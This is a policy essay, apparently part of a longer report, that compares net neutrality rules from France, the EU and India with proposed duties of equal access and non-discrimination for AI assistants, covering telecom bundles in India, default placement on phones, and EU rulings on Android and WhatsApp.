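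Even where the argument succeeds, it supports the purposes of net neutrality, which are users' freedom to choose and newcomers' freedom to offer something new. It doesn't follow that the rule of equal treatment should also apply to AI assistants. Arcep seems to agree, judging by its recommendations.

### The six recommendations

Arcep groups its proposals under six headings:

1. Reaffirm the open internet as an aim of policy on AI, study the effects further, and in the long term consider writing that aim into Europe's digital laws.
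2. Develop open protocols, or shared technical rules, between AI services and the websites and apps they use. AI companies would respect the files in which websites tell automated visitors to stay out, and would use separately identifiable crawlers for training, for search and for agents that act for users.
3. Create fair conditions for using other people's content, including ways for websites to charge for each automated visit, and fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to data for small AI developers. For news, Arcep suggests borrowing from the French rules on digital newsstands.
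4. Use existing European law, above all the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers because others must go through them to reach users.
5. Make AI services easier to assess, with common tests, data for independent researchers, and measures of how diverse their sources are.
6. Give users more control. They should be able to switch off built-in AI features, choose another provider for them, and set the types of sources they prefer. An assistant should also tell them when someone has paid for what it shows.

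The most concrete duties to competing assistants are under the fourth heading. Arcep wants the Digital Markets Act adapted to let users replace a gatekeeper's built-in assistant and let other companies' agents use the gatekeeper's tools, such as its search engine. It also cites the Data Act, which makes it easier to change cloud provider and might help people take their data to another assistant. The Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce risks to freedom of expression, and Arcep thinks some AI services could come to count as such engines.

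Arcep does not ask for equal treatment of every source. Its third heading comes closest because it uses the language of non-discrimination, but it covers the terms on which publishers and AI companies deal with each other. A newspaper with a fair contract would still have no right to appear in any particular answer. The list also has no rules for how an assistant should rank hotels. A hotel that suspected unfair ranking would get disclosure of payments and perhaps an independent researcher's audit, much less than a customer could demand of a railway.

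### BEREC's study and the Digital Networks Act

Arcep hoped that European regulators would take up the subject together, and BEREC added a report on it to its 2026 work programme. According to BEREC's *Digital Markets*, the report will examine competition in AI, possibly including how "algorithmic prioritisation" skews it, and AI's effects on internet openness. BEREC had not listed the report among its published documents by late July 2026.

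BEREC says openness can be defined as users' ability to access and distribute information "without unlawful interference or discrimination", together with their ability to innovate. This definition rules out only unlawful interference or discrimination, and no net neutrality law covers an assistant's choice of sources. An assistant might therefore favour its maker's partners and still count as open, unless competition or consumer law forbade it. The report will have to define what assistants should not do before it can assess their conduct.

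The European Commission has proposed a Digital Networks Act that would absorb the 2015 net neutrality regulation into a larger telecoms law. In a position paper of June 2, BEREC (2026) welcomed the fact that the proposal keeps net neutrality as a fundamental principle, along with nearly all the substantive provisions. It objected that the proposal leaves out the regulation's preamble, which regulators use to interpret the rules and which includes the explanation that traffic management does not require monitoring content. BEREC also questioned a new power for the Commission to set detailed conditions for specialised services, and asked that the Commission at least be required to obtain BEREC's opinion first.

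Aliperto (2026), in *Dna, le associazioni dei consumatori*, reported that 41 signatories, led by the consumer federation BEUC, the Internet Society and the digital rights group epicenter.works, opposed parts of the proposal. Telecompaper's *Netnod signs joint statement warning of risks* reports that the Nordic infrastructure company Netnod signed a joint statement saying the act "threatens to weaken" the existing rules. BEREC's paper deals only with internet providers and their regulators, and does not ask legislators to extend the equal-treatment rule to assistants.

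## India's ban on zero-rating and its reasons

European legislators left regulators and courts to decide what net neutrality means for zero-rating. India banned the practice outright on February 8, 2016, when the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) issued the *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*. TRAI attached a memorandum explaining its reasons. Those reasons matter more than the ban itself to anyone who wants duties for AI assistants, because most of them concern how a company can steer what people see without blocking anything.

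### Free Basics and Airtel Zero

Facebook launched Free Basics in India in 2015. Customers of its partner operator could open a limited set of websites and services, including Facebook, without paying for data. Websites needed Facebook's approval to join. The same year Airtel, one of India's largest operators, announced Airtel Zero, under which app makers would pay for the data their customers used. TRAI described both designs in its memorandum without naming either scheme.

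Activist groups called Facebook a private gatekeeper to the internet and complained that its Free Basics service had little local content and collected users' data, according to the technology publication Rest of World. TRAI opened a consultation on December 9, 2015 and issued its rules two months later. It heard from 15 operators, eight operators' associations and 42 other organisations. It also received a great many comments from individuals, most of which did not address its questions. Many of these comments probably came from Facebook's campaign urging its Indian users to send TRAI a ready-made message supporting Free Basics.

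### What the regulations forbid

An operator may not charge different tariffs for data "based on the content accessed, transmitted or received by the consumer". Content includes apps and services, and a tariff includes free data and refunds. An operator must therefore charge the same rate for data on one social network as on another, and the same for watching videos as for shopping.

A second clause forbids operators from making any agreement, with anyone, that has the same effect. The regulations bind only the government and companies with a telecom licence. TRAI therefore had no authority over Facebook under them, but it could stop every Indian operator from offering Free Basics. Facebook withdrew the service from India within days.

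Despite the ban, operators may cut prices for access to emergency services, or during a grave public emergency, if they report the reduction within seven working days. Closed networks that are separate from the internet are exempt unless an operator uses one to evade the ban. Operators may also give data away, provided customers can use it anywhere online.

TRAI can order an operator to withdraw a tariff and can fine it 50,000 rupees a day, up to five million rupees (about $75,000 at the time). Even the maximum fine is trivial for a company of Airtel's size, so the power to order withdrawal matters much more.

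### TRAI's six premises

TRAI's argument comes down to six premises:

1. Price differences steer what people use. Operators' licences already promised subscribers unrestricted access to lawful content. TRAI regarded a price difference as an indirect restriction, because it makes some content more attractive and so changes what people do online.
2. First-time users are steered most. Most Indians were not yet online, and TRAI feared that an operator's selection would shape their knowledge and outlook. It conceded that steering "might not be a major concern" where most people already had access.
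3. The operator becomes a gatekeeper. TRAI used that word only when summarising what opponents of zero-rating had told it. Its own version is more technical. An operator sits at one edge of the internet and depends on many other networks to deliver each packet, so it should not set prices by content for data that it does not carry alone.
4. Small content firms lose. Large firms can bargain for better terms, and the danger grows when an operator also sells content of its own.
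5. Free speech includes access to diverse sources. TRAI cited Supreme Court rulings from 1985 and 1995 that the constitutional right covers receiving information and hearing a range of opinions.
6. A clear rule made in advance beats case-by-case review. TRAI took this argument from the law professor Barbara van Schewick. Under case-by-case review, companies don't know what the regulator will allow, each investigation is expensive, and firms with money for lawyers have an advantage over start-ups and users.

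The first and fourth premises are predictions. TRAI offered no measurements of how Free Basics users behaved and named no small firm that had lost customers. Operators had told it there was no evidence of harm. Opponents of zero-rating answered that once such schemes had spread, the damage might be impossible to measure or undo. That is a fair reason to act early, but it could also justify banning many harmless things, so the predictions have to be plausible in themselves. The prediction about bargaining power seems plausible, since a small website can't pay for its visitors' data as easily as a large one can.

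TRAI also decided that better disclosure would not be enough. Internet access is an experience good, which people can judge only after using it. TRAI thought many customers would not understand the information anyway.

### The case for partial access

Facebook mainly argued that a few free websites are better than none. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *The Times of India* that half of the people who first came online through Free Basics were paying for the full internet within 30 days. He called the service "a bridge to the full internet and digital equality" (quoted in Fortune, 2015).

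There is also a respectable economic argument for letting operators discriminate on price. An operator that must sell everyone the same product will tend to set a price that suits wealthier customers and lose the rest. If it can also sell a cheap, limited version, as railways do with second-class seats, it can serve poorer people without cutting the price for everyone else. Operators pointed out to TRAI that suppliers of water, electricity and gas also charge different prices.

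In reply, TRAI questioned how people who were offline because they couldn't afford data would later afford the full internet. If Zuckerberg's figure is accurate, half of the new users could. But the figure came from Facebook and did not show how many of them would have bought data anyway. In 2016 the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which campaigns for cheaper connections, surveyed mobile users in eight developing countries and found that most users of zero-rated services had been online before. This weakens the claim that zero-rating leads offline people to the full internet, though it doesn't show that anyone was worse off for using it.

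The two sides disagreed about what to compare Free Basics with. Facebook compared it with no internet access at all. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the digital policy publication MediaNama and campaigned against Free Basics, compared it with free access to the whole internet. In *The Times of India*, he accused Facebook of "rejecting the option of giving the poor free access" to the open web. *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'*, a scholarly account, describes the controversy as a contest between market-directed and social-justice ideas of what access means.

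TRAI sided with Pahwa and later consulted on ways to offer free data without letting anyone act as gatekeeper, according to TelecomTalk's *Trai considers allowing free Internet within Net Neutrality via new consultation paper*. His case grew stronger months after the ban, when Reliance Jio, a new operator owned by India's richest man, gave every subscriber unlimited data, calls and texts for nearly six months. Jio signed up 50 million people in a little over two months, according to Rest of World.

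Jio showed that free access to the whole internet was commercially possible on a huge scale, though few operators could afford such an offer. It is unclear whether the poorest benefited, since they may not have owned a suitable phone, and many of the 50 million had presumably been online already. The ban probably reduced access in India only slightly, but this was partly because India was lucky to have Jio. A poorer country without such an operator might have lost more.

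### Two European rulings

TRAI observed in 2016 that the European Union reviewed zero-rating case by case, while Chile and the Netherlands prohibited it. The EU's Court of Justice has since reached a position close to India's, though in a different way.

The court's first ruling, in September 2020, concerned the Hungarian operator Telenor. One of its packages came with a gigabyte of data, but six apps, including Facebook and WhatsApp, did not count towards it. Once customers used up the gigabyte, those six kept running at full speed while Telenor slowed everything else. The court held that this breached the duty to treat traffic equally, and that a regulator could find a breach without first measuring the effect on users. It also thought such packages could limit users' freedom to choose among apps if enough people bought them.

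Three German cases followed in September 2021. Vodafone and Telekom Deutschland sold options that zero-rated their partners' apps under conditions such as Telekom's cap on video speed. The German courts had asked only about the conditions, but the Court of Justice held that an option which leaves some traffic uncounted for commercial reasons is itself incompatible with equal treatment. It therefore did not need to examine the conditions separately.

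Regulators in both Europe and India can act without proving harm in each case. But TRAI, the Indian regulator, based its argument on how prices steer people, whereas the European court relied mainly on a legal duty to treat internet traffic equally. The court's reasoning hardly applies to an assistant's choice of hotels, which is not traffic management. TRAI's concern could apply, because an assistant can also steer people.

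### Applying the premises to assistants

A default assistant works somewhat like a zero price, because using it takes no effort, using a rival takes some, and people tend to stay with what they already have. Steering within an answer can be stronger than anything TRAI had to consider. A Free Basics user could find out that other websites existed and would cost money, but a traveller whose assistant describes four hotels in Lyon gets no list of the ones it left out.

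However, operators add zero-rating to a service that works without it. If a regulator removes the price difference, every website still loads. A regulator can't remove an assistant's choice of sources in the same way, because choosing them is the service. TRAI's first premise is therefore a good reason to worry about how assistants choose, but it does not support banning them from choosing.

The argument about first-time users has weakened in India. TRAI conceded that steering matters less once most people are online, and the country had more than 900 million internet users by November 2025, according to the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*. Many of those users are new to assistants, and a student who starts with Gemini may come to see it as the normal way to look things up. But she can still open any website at the same data rate, which a Free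 Basics user who couldn't pay for data could not do.

TRAI's technical version of the gatekeeper argument hardly applies to AI assistants, because an operator passes data along a chain of networks that other companies run, while an assistant's maker controls how the answer is written. The broader version fits better, especially when a telecom company picks the assistant. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia warned in Analytics India Magazine that operators become gatekeepers when their customers default to one assistant. An operator that chooses an assistant for millions of people is doing roughly what it did when it chose which websites they could open for free.

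The premise about small firms also applies to hotels that can't pay for prominence and to new assistants whose makers can't afford to offer them for free. It is harder to apply when the smaller company benefits from a deal, as Perplexity did from its deal with Airtel.

India's idea of free speech is a good aim for AI assistants because it includes the reader's interest in hearing several views. But TRAI could protect that interest by requiring operators to ignore content, and an assistant can't ignore content.

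TRAI's sixth premise counts against a duty of equal treatment in answers. Anyone can check a data tariff against a price list, but whether an assistant ranked two hotels fairly depends on the traveller's request, so a regulator would have to investigate case by case. That would impose the costs TRAI wanted to avoid, and Google could bear them more easily than a start-up. Clear rules set in advance are much more feasible for deals between operators and assistant makers.

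The memorandum's reasoning also weakens the case for relying on disclosure. TRAI thought customers could at least judge internet access after using it, but a traveller who stays at a hotel recommended by an AI assistant still doesn't know whether the assistant left out a better one. Lists of sources and labels on paid placements may help, but if TRAI's reasoning is right, their benefit is probably limited.

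### Free assistants from Airtel, Jio and OpenAI

In 2025 three companies gave Indians paid versions of AI assistants for free. On July 17 Airtel offered all its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an assistant built around web search. Bharti Airtel's *Airtel partners with Perplexity, powers every single of its 360mn customers* (2025) values the subscription at 17,000 rupees, or about $200. Perplexity soon became the most downloaded app in Apple's Indian store, overtaking ChatGPT in daily downloads.

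Jio followed in October with 18 free months of Google's paid Gemini plan, but only for customers on its Unlimited 5G plans. It began with 18- to 25-year-olds and then opened the offer to everyone on those plans, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel Leads India’s AI Shift With Perplexity Pro for All Customers*. Vengattil and Jahan reported for Reuters that the offer was for all 505 million Jio users, which was broader than the actual terms.

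OpenAI dealt with users directly. From November 4, 2025 it gave Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid version.

Tarun Pathak, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the BBC that "the plan is to get Indians hooked". He thought the number of subscribers would be significant even if only 5% of free users went on to subscribe. Pahwa told Rest of World that the Airtel deal would bring Perplexity users and help it raise money, since it was not a household name like ChatGPT and had nothing like WhatsApp to distribute it. On this account, the bundle helped a newcomer compete with Google and OpenAI, and a ban would have protected the larger firms. An Indian start-up might see it differently. Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, told the same publication that the dominance of American models could affect innovation within India.

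#### Why a free subscription is not free data

The 2016 regulations cover the price of "data services", meaning services for sending and receiving data over the internet. A customer uses her data to reach Perplexity Pro, as she would to reach a newspaper subscription. Airtel can charge her the usual rate for the data she uses when she asks it a question, which is the same rate per megabyte as for a rival assistant. If Airtel stopped counting Perplexity's data against her allowance, it would break the rule.

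Jio's Gemini offer is probably lawful, because TRAI's clause on indirect arrangements forbids only those that make the price of data depend on content, and Jio's customers pay the same for their plan whether or not they open Gemini. A critic could reply that the clause bars operators from using refunds "or other methods" to make some content cheaper to access, and a gift worth 17,000 rupees does make Perplexity cheaper. This argument is strongest against Jio, because its Gemini subscription comes with a data plan and the regulations define a tariff to include "related conditions".

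The Secretariat's *Airtel Is Giving Free Perplexity AI* notes that India's framework prevents preferential data rates but does not address AI services bundled with mobile plans. The law firm AZB & Partners (2025) also sees a gap, and proposes that TRAI extend its standards on service quality and consumer protection to AI companies whose products come with a telecom plan. BEREC's guidelines on the European rules similarly allow an operator to give new subscribers a music app for a while, provided it neither favours the app's traffic nor prices that traffic differently.

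OpenAI's offer is even further from the regulations because it involved no operator for TRAI to regulate. A free year of ChatGPT Go might still shape a user's habits just as much as a free year of Gemini.

#### When the free year ends

The OpenAI offer has begun to run out. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) reports that subscriptions renew at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels. Some people who try to cancel are reportedly offered three months at 99 rupees a month (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, 2026). The discount may appear after they tell OpenAI that the price is too high and that they are choosing Gemini instead. OpenAI would have little need to cut its price by three quarters if its users were firmly locked in, although automatic renewal still makes money from users who don't act.

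OpenAI can also profit from these users through advertising. In August 2026 it announced that it would show ads in India to users of the free version and ChatGPT Go. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports that the ads appear below the answer and are clearly labelled. As long as they stay there, they don't affect which hotels the answer recommends.

In January 2026, Perplexity's new billing rules clashed with Airtel's promise of a free year. Padmanabhan (2026), in *From ‘free for a year’ to card-on-file*, described Airtel's customers as confused and angry. Ordinary consumer law could deal with that kind of broken promise without a duty of non-discrimination.

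#### What regulators and critics have said

TRAI appears not to have ruled on any of these offers. In October 2026 it proposed making operators accountable for failures of the AI in their networks and services, including AI they buy from others, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). The proposal covers safety and reliability and would not give rival assistants equal access to an operator's customers.

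Competition law may be the more likely route. A 2025 column in Business Standard linked Free Basics and Airtel Zero to the Perplexity deal, which the columnist thought could lock users into the two companies' "walled ecosystems". The column also cited a parliamentary committee that had just urged the government to write advance rules for technology gatekeepers, covering practices such as tying and bundling. Those rules could apply to Google as well as Jio.

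India's telecom department has asked TRAI to review the whole net neutrality framework. The Pioneer's *DoT asks TRAI to review net neutrality framework* reports that the request followed a dispute over network slicing, which divides a 5G network into separate virtual networks of different quality. Airtel had sold a premium plan that promised better service during congestion, and argued that the plan was lawful because it treated all content alike. According to Developing Telecoms, TRAI had already said it would judge such services case by case. In 2016 it had rejected case-by-case review of data prices as costly and unpredictable.

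Pahwa has been more consistent. In comments to TRAI, Pahwa (2023) opposed gateways, preferential listing and differential pricing. In October 2026 he warned that differentiated service could hinder innovation, according to Business Standard's *Telecom leaders call for net neutrality relook, flexibility in 5G slicing* (2026). Both times he was talking about networks.

If TRAI wanted to regulate the bundles, it could model the rule on its exception for free data. Operators may give away data that customers can use on any website, and TRAI could likewise let them give away credit that customers can spend on any assistant. Small assistants would then have a chance of being picked. But Perplexity would have little reason to help pay for credit that people could spend on Gemini, so operators would probably give away fewer subscriptions.

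## Default placement of assistants on phones, browsers and apps

An Indian telecom operator can give its customers an assistant, but the customers still have to open the app. A company that controls a phone's operating system, a browser or a popular messaging app has more influence, because it decides which assistant opens by default and what the others can do once installed. A non-discrimination duty here would bind that company and benefit rival assistants.

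Lawmakers could choose among three duties of increasing strength. They could ban exclusive contracts, so that a phone maker paid to carry Gemini could also carry ChatGPT. They could require that users be able to switch assistants easily. Or they could require the platform's owner to give every assistant the same technical access as its own.

### What a default assistant can do

A wake word works only with the operating system's help, because the phone has to keep listening while its screen is off. An assistant that the user installs herself may open only when she taps its icon.

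Pre-installation gives an assistant an advantage even without a button. In 2018 the European Commission found that Google had required phone makers to pre-install Google Search and Chrome in order to license its app store. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre generally sceptical of platform regulation, the Commission reasoned that when an app is already installed, users are less likely to download a rival and phone makers have less reason to install one. In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed a €4.125 billion fine over Google's Android practices, as PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* reports.

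An assistant also needs access to the rest of the phone. Gemini can respond to what is on the screen, find a flight number in the user's email when someone messages to ask for it, and order food by operating a delivery app in a hidden window. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes many of these functions as available almost exclusively to Gemini on Android. A traveller who prefers ChatGPT could therefore install it and still find that it can do less for her than Gemini.

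### Why people keep the default

The best evidence comes from search engines. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches. A browser extension recorded their searches until two months after the first survey. The economists changed the users' defaults in several ways to separate the possible reasons for Google's large market share.

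Researchers asked one group of people which search engine they wanted and helped them set it up. In this group, only 1.2% of the Google users moved to Bing, while 14% of the Bing users moved to Google. If many people had stayed with Google only because changing the setting was a nuisance, far more should have left.

A second group was offered money, usually $10, to use another search engine for two weeks and then choose again. A third of the Google users who took $10 to try Bing chose to keep Bing once they were no longer paid to use it. Two thirds of those who did said it was better than they had expected. They had apparently underrated Bing because they had never used it.

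The economists offered a third group $10 to change the default for only two days, and did not change it back afterwards. Of the Google users, 81% accepted, and 46% of those were still using Bing two months later. When asked why, 38% of those who stayed said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

Defaults persist partly because many people don't think about them, and partly because people who never switch don't learn how good the alternatives are. In one economic model, about a third of users are persistently inattentive, while the effort of switching is negligible.

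Choice screens, which make users pick a service when they set up a device or browser, seem to have little effect on market share. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's share of the US desktop market by only 1.3 percentage points. They cite an earlier study by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo that also found small effects from the European Union's choice screen. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points, but the average consumer would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would stay with a search engine they liked less. A more promising design would start everyone on Bing and show the choice screen later. In their model, this cuts Google's share by 15 points and leaves consumers about as well off as before.

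These results may not carry over fully to AI assistants. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on a phone. The simulations also compare just two search engines, one of them already well known. In an earlier experiment, described in Competition Policy International, people assigned Bing had a higher opinion of it after trying it, but those assigned Yahoo did not change their opinion much, even though the two used the same search algorithm. A default may last only if users already consider the product respectable.

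ChatGPT reached a very large public even though OpenAI did not own a phone operating system or a major browser. People will evidently seek out an assistant they have heard is good, even when it isn't the default. Defaults probably matter more for lesser-known assistants, and for quick requests that a user makes while driving or cooking.

### Banning exclusive deals

The United States has so far chosen the weakest of the three duties. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying for default placement, on which it spends about $26 billion a year. In September 2025 he barred Google from paying phone makers or browser companies to carry its main apps exclusively or to refuse rival search or AI products. He also barred it from bundling default deals across several products, devices or access points. The restrictions cover the Gemini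 app, so Google cannot pay phone makers to keep ChatGPT off their phones.

Google may still pay to be the default. Mehta thought such payments "more palatable" than in 2024, because investors were putting huge sums into AI companies that might compete with Google. He said he hoped Google would not simply outbid them, and that he was prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover. He also refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in Chrome. Other AI companies promote their assistants in their own products, and he said the court would "not hobble Google's competitiveness" by forbidding only Google to do so.

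Google has appealed and sought to suspend the parts of the remedy that would give rivals more of its search index and records of how people use its search engine. It argued that sharing them would cause irreparable harm.

Cristian Santesteban, who has consulted for a client opposed to Google, argues in ProMarket that Mehta was too hopeful. An independent company such as Perplexity may not be able to match what Google can pay out of its search profits. Google needs to win only enough of the busiest access points to receive most of the requests. Google learns from each request whether its answer satisfied the user, what she asked next and perhaps what she bought. It can use this information to improve its answers, which makes its assistant harder to beat at the next auction.

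The first part of this argument is convincing, since a ban on exclusivity doesn't help a rival that loses every auction. The second part needs evidence. Allcott and colleagues estimated that if Bing had Google's data on searches and clicks, the share of results that users clicked on would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8% for searches Bing had not seen before. They call this estimate speculative, and an assistant may improve more from whole conversations than a search engine does from clicks. Santesteban sensibly proposes measuring the effect, for instance by tracking where people ask their questions after a phone maker changes its default.

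### Srinivasan's proposal for easy switching

Srinivasan would add a duty to make switching easy. A phone maker could still ship its phones with a default assistant, but users could assign the button or wake word to another one through a simple setting. Her proposal for "assistant neutrality" also includes a ban on exclusive contracts for these access points, disclosure of sources, paid access to search indexes, and independent oversight with a few published measures of how well companies comply.

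She bases the proposal on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair methods of competition. In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC said Section 5 covers coercive or deceptive practices at an early stage, before they would break the main antitrust laws. A default that is hard to change might qualify. Using Section 5 would then be faster than bringing a monopoly case, which took five years from complaint to remedy against Google. But the policy statement doesn't bind the courts, and a later commission can abandon it.

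Srinivasan presents her proposal as the least restrictive option, and it is modest. She rejects choice screens as confusing and does not ask for free data. Letting users reassign a button has only small drawbacks, and users who want another assistant would clearly benefit.

The search experiment suggests, however, that few people would use the setting. Even when the economists made switching easy by guiding participants through it, nearly all of the Google users stayed with Google. Srinivasan's published measures would not reveal this problem, because they would count non-exclusive contracts, grants of access to data and answers with sources. A phone maker could score perfectly while almost everyone kept using the assistant that came with the phone. Counting how many users had tried a second assistant would be more informative.

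A user gains little by switching if her new assistant can't read her screen or send a message for her. Someone who moved from Google to Bing in the experiment got a complete search engine, but someone who switches assistants on Android would get one with fewer abilities than the one she left. Easy switching therefore helps users much more when rival assistants have equal technical access.

### Opening Android to rival assistants

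Article 6(7) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the same operating-system features that its own services use. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified how this duty applies to Google and AI assistants. About 60% of Europe's mobile users have Android devices.

The decision covers eleven features, which fall into four groups:

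| What the assistant needs | What Google must open to rivals |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to start it | The long press on the home button, and wake words |
| Information about what the user is doing | Data that apps store on the phone, suggestions based on context, and live input from the microphone, camera and screen |
| The ability to act | Tasks inside other apps, automated use of an app's screen, and system settings |
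| Computing resources | The AI models already on the phone, the means to run other models there, and permission to work in the background |

Google may not charge for access or reserve it for the default assistant. Rivals must also have equal access on Android phones from other manufacturers. When Google adds a function to one of the eleven features, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini. Users decide whether an assistant may use each feature, and app makers decide which data and tasks to share.

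Google must comply in the next major version of Android, and by August 1, 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen at once, each for its own wake word. A user could then ask one assistant for directions and another for a recipe without changing settings. That might do more to introduce people to rival assistants than a choice screen would, since they could try a second one without giving up the first.

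The decision does not regulate default placement. Phone makers may still pre-install assistants, choose one as the default and accept payment for the position. A rival that can't afford to pay will thus have the same abilities as Gemini, but users will still have to find it themselves.

A second decision, issued the same day, requires Google to share search data with other search engines from January 2027. AI chatbots that offer search are also eligible, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google must anonymise the data and may charge a price set by a formula. This arrangement is close to the paid access Srinivasan wants. Both decisions are binding, though Google can challenge them in court. Neither carries a fine, because the proceedings specify what the law requires and do not determine whether Google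 has broken it.

#### Security and who certifies rivals

An assistant is more useful if it can read messages and operate a banking app, but it could then do great harm if its maker were dishonest or if someone used a malicious web page to trick it into sending money. Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act lets a gatekeeper take measures to protect the integrity of its system, provided they are strictly necessary and proportionate and the gatekeeper justifies them.

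The Commission gave this concern more weight in the final decision than in its April draft. The Commission now lets Google restrict five features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards: screen automation, tasks inside other apps, system settings, stored app data and suggestions based on context. Google must publish the terms by May 1, 2027 and decide on each application within four weeks. It may not add commercial conditions.

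Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, objects that Google will be certifying its own competitors. The five restricted features are among the most valuable to a rival. Independent bodies can also issue certificates, but Google approves those bodies. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. Some of the standards are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The commentary contrasts this with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, in which it said that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over who benefits from access.

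It makes sense to treat assistants more strictly than headphones or watches, because an assistant can act inside a user's bank or email account. But that doesn't justify letting Google run the tests. A similar problem arose after the FCC's 1968 Carterfone decision allowed customers to connect other companies' equipment to AT&T's network. AT&T insisted on placing its own protective device between the network and the equipment, and in the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with a registration programme run by the FCC. An independent testing programme for assistants, with Gemini taking the same tests, would protect users without giving Google a say over its rivals.

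Wolters Kluwer points out that the final version will also be harder to enforce than the draft. It less often requires Google to open specific programming interfaces, which any developer can test, and more often describes the result that rivals must be able to achieve. Google will also have to publish fewer of its progress reports. If a small developer's assistant responds more slowly than Gemini, the developer may therefore struggle to tell whether the cause is Google or the developer's own code.

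### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Until January 2026, AI assistants could talk to WhatsApp users in the same way as other businesses, such as online travel agencies, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. In October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced new terms that barred companies whose main product was an AI assistant. A hotel could still use a bot to answer its guests, but ChatGPT could no longer operate on WhatsApp. Meta's own assistant remained in WhatsApp's search bar, and users could not remove it.

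Competition authorities in Italy, Brazil and the European Union issued interim orders, which protect competitors during an investigation without deciding whether Meta broke the law. Italy's authority had been investigating since July 2025 over how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms.

The Brazilian case began when Luzia and Zapia, two small makers of assistants, complained that the terms could close the Brazilian market for AI services in messaging, because WhatsApp is so widely used there. The Brazilian authority, CADE, suspended the terms in January 2026, and its tribunal unanimously upheld the order in March. When Meta began charging for messages sent by AI chatbots, the tribunal treated the charge as a breach and confirmed a fine of 250,000 reais (about $50,000) a day. Six days later, on April 29, a federal court suspended the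 fine and told the parties to seek a settlement, MLex reports.

Meta tried the same approach in Europe, readmitting rival assistants to WhatsApp for a fee in March 2026. In April the European Commission provisionally found that the fee had the same effect as the old ban. On June 9 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five days and keep it in place until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The case was brought under ordinary antitrust law rather than the Digital Markets Act, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies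 would get for free what many European businesses pay for.

The Commission rejected Meta's three main arguments. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that chatbots put technical pressure on it, and that the fee restored meaningful access.

The argument about need is partly right, because ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot can reach people through their own apps and websites. Luzia and Zapia have no comparable way to reach users, so the ban hurt them much more. If the court decides Meta's appeal on whether WhatsApp is indispensable or merely useful, the answer may depend on which of these competitors it considers.

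The technical argument justifies less than Meta wanted. If chatbots send too many messages, Meta could limit how many messages any business sends, or charge every heavy user for the extra capacity, whether or not the sender is an AI company. Wu recommended the same approach for internet providers worried about online games.

### The objections to equal access

ICLE set out its objections in comments to the French competition authority, written before the Commission's final decisions on Android and WhatsApp. It accepts that a dominant company can break the law by tying, which means requiring customers who want one product to take another as well. To prove tying, an authority must show that the products are distinct, that the company is dominant in the first, that users have no real choice, and that the practice could exclude competitors. ICLE thinks this test works well enough for AI, and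 that regulators should not presume harm whenever a company builds an assistant into its own products.

One of its reasons is that integration can make products better. A user may well want an assistant that works with her email from the first day. An equal-access duty still lets Google build Gemini into Android as closely as it likes, as long as other assistants can use the same features. The duty might slow Google down, since it has to document each new function and release it to everyone at once. The working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), which calls the draft Android rules "well-targeted", predicts that they will strengthen incentives to innovate overall. That seems plausible for companies that currently can't offer a full assistant on Android, though nobody can measure the effect before 2027.

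ICLE also argues that the market is changing too quickly to predict who will dominate it. It cites estimates that ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86% in the year to March 2025 to roughly 65% in January 2026. This is good evidence against treating ChatGPT as a permanent monopoly, but weaker evidence against duties on Google, because ChatGPT lost ground amid growing competition from Gemini, the assistant with the best placement on Android. Gemini also improved during that time, so the figures cannot show how much of its growth came from placement.

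Meta AI is a better example for ICLE. Despite its position in WhatsApp, it had less than 1% of chatbot traffic in January 2026, so pre-installation evidently does not guarantee success. But traffic figures may omit much of what people do inside WhatsApp, and Meta's ban on rivals had only just taken effect, so the figure is weak evidence of what would have happened had the ban remained.

Finally, ICLE objects that the rules are lopsided. The Digital Markets Act covers an assistant that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service, but it may not cover ChatGPT, however large it becomes. This difference is justified for access to phones, because Google controls Android and OpenAI does not. It would be harder to defend if other companies came to depend on ChatGPT to reach their customers.

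### How close each duty comes to carriage

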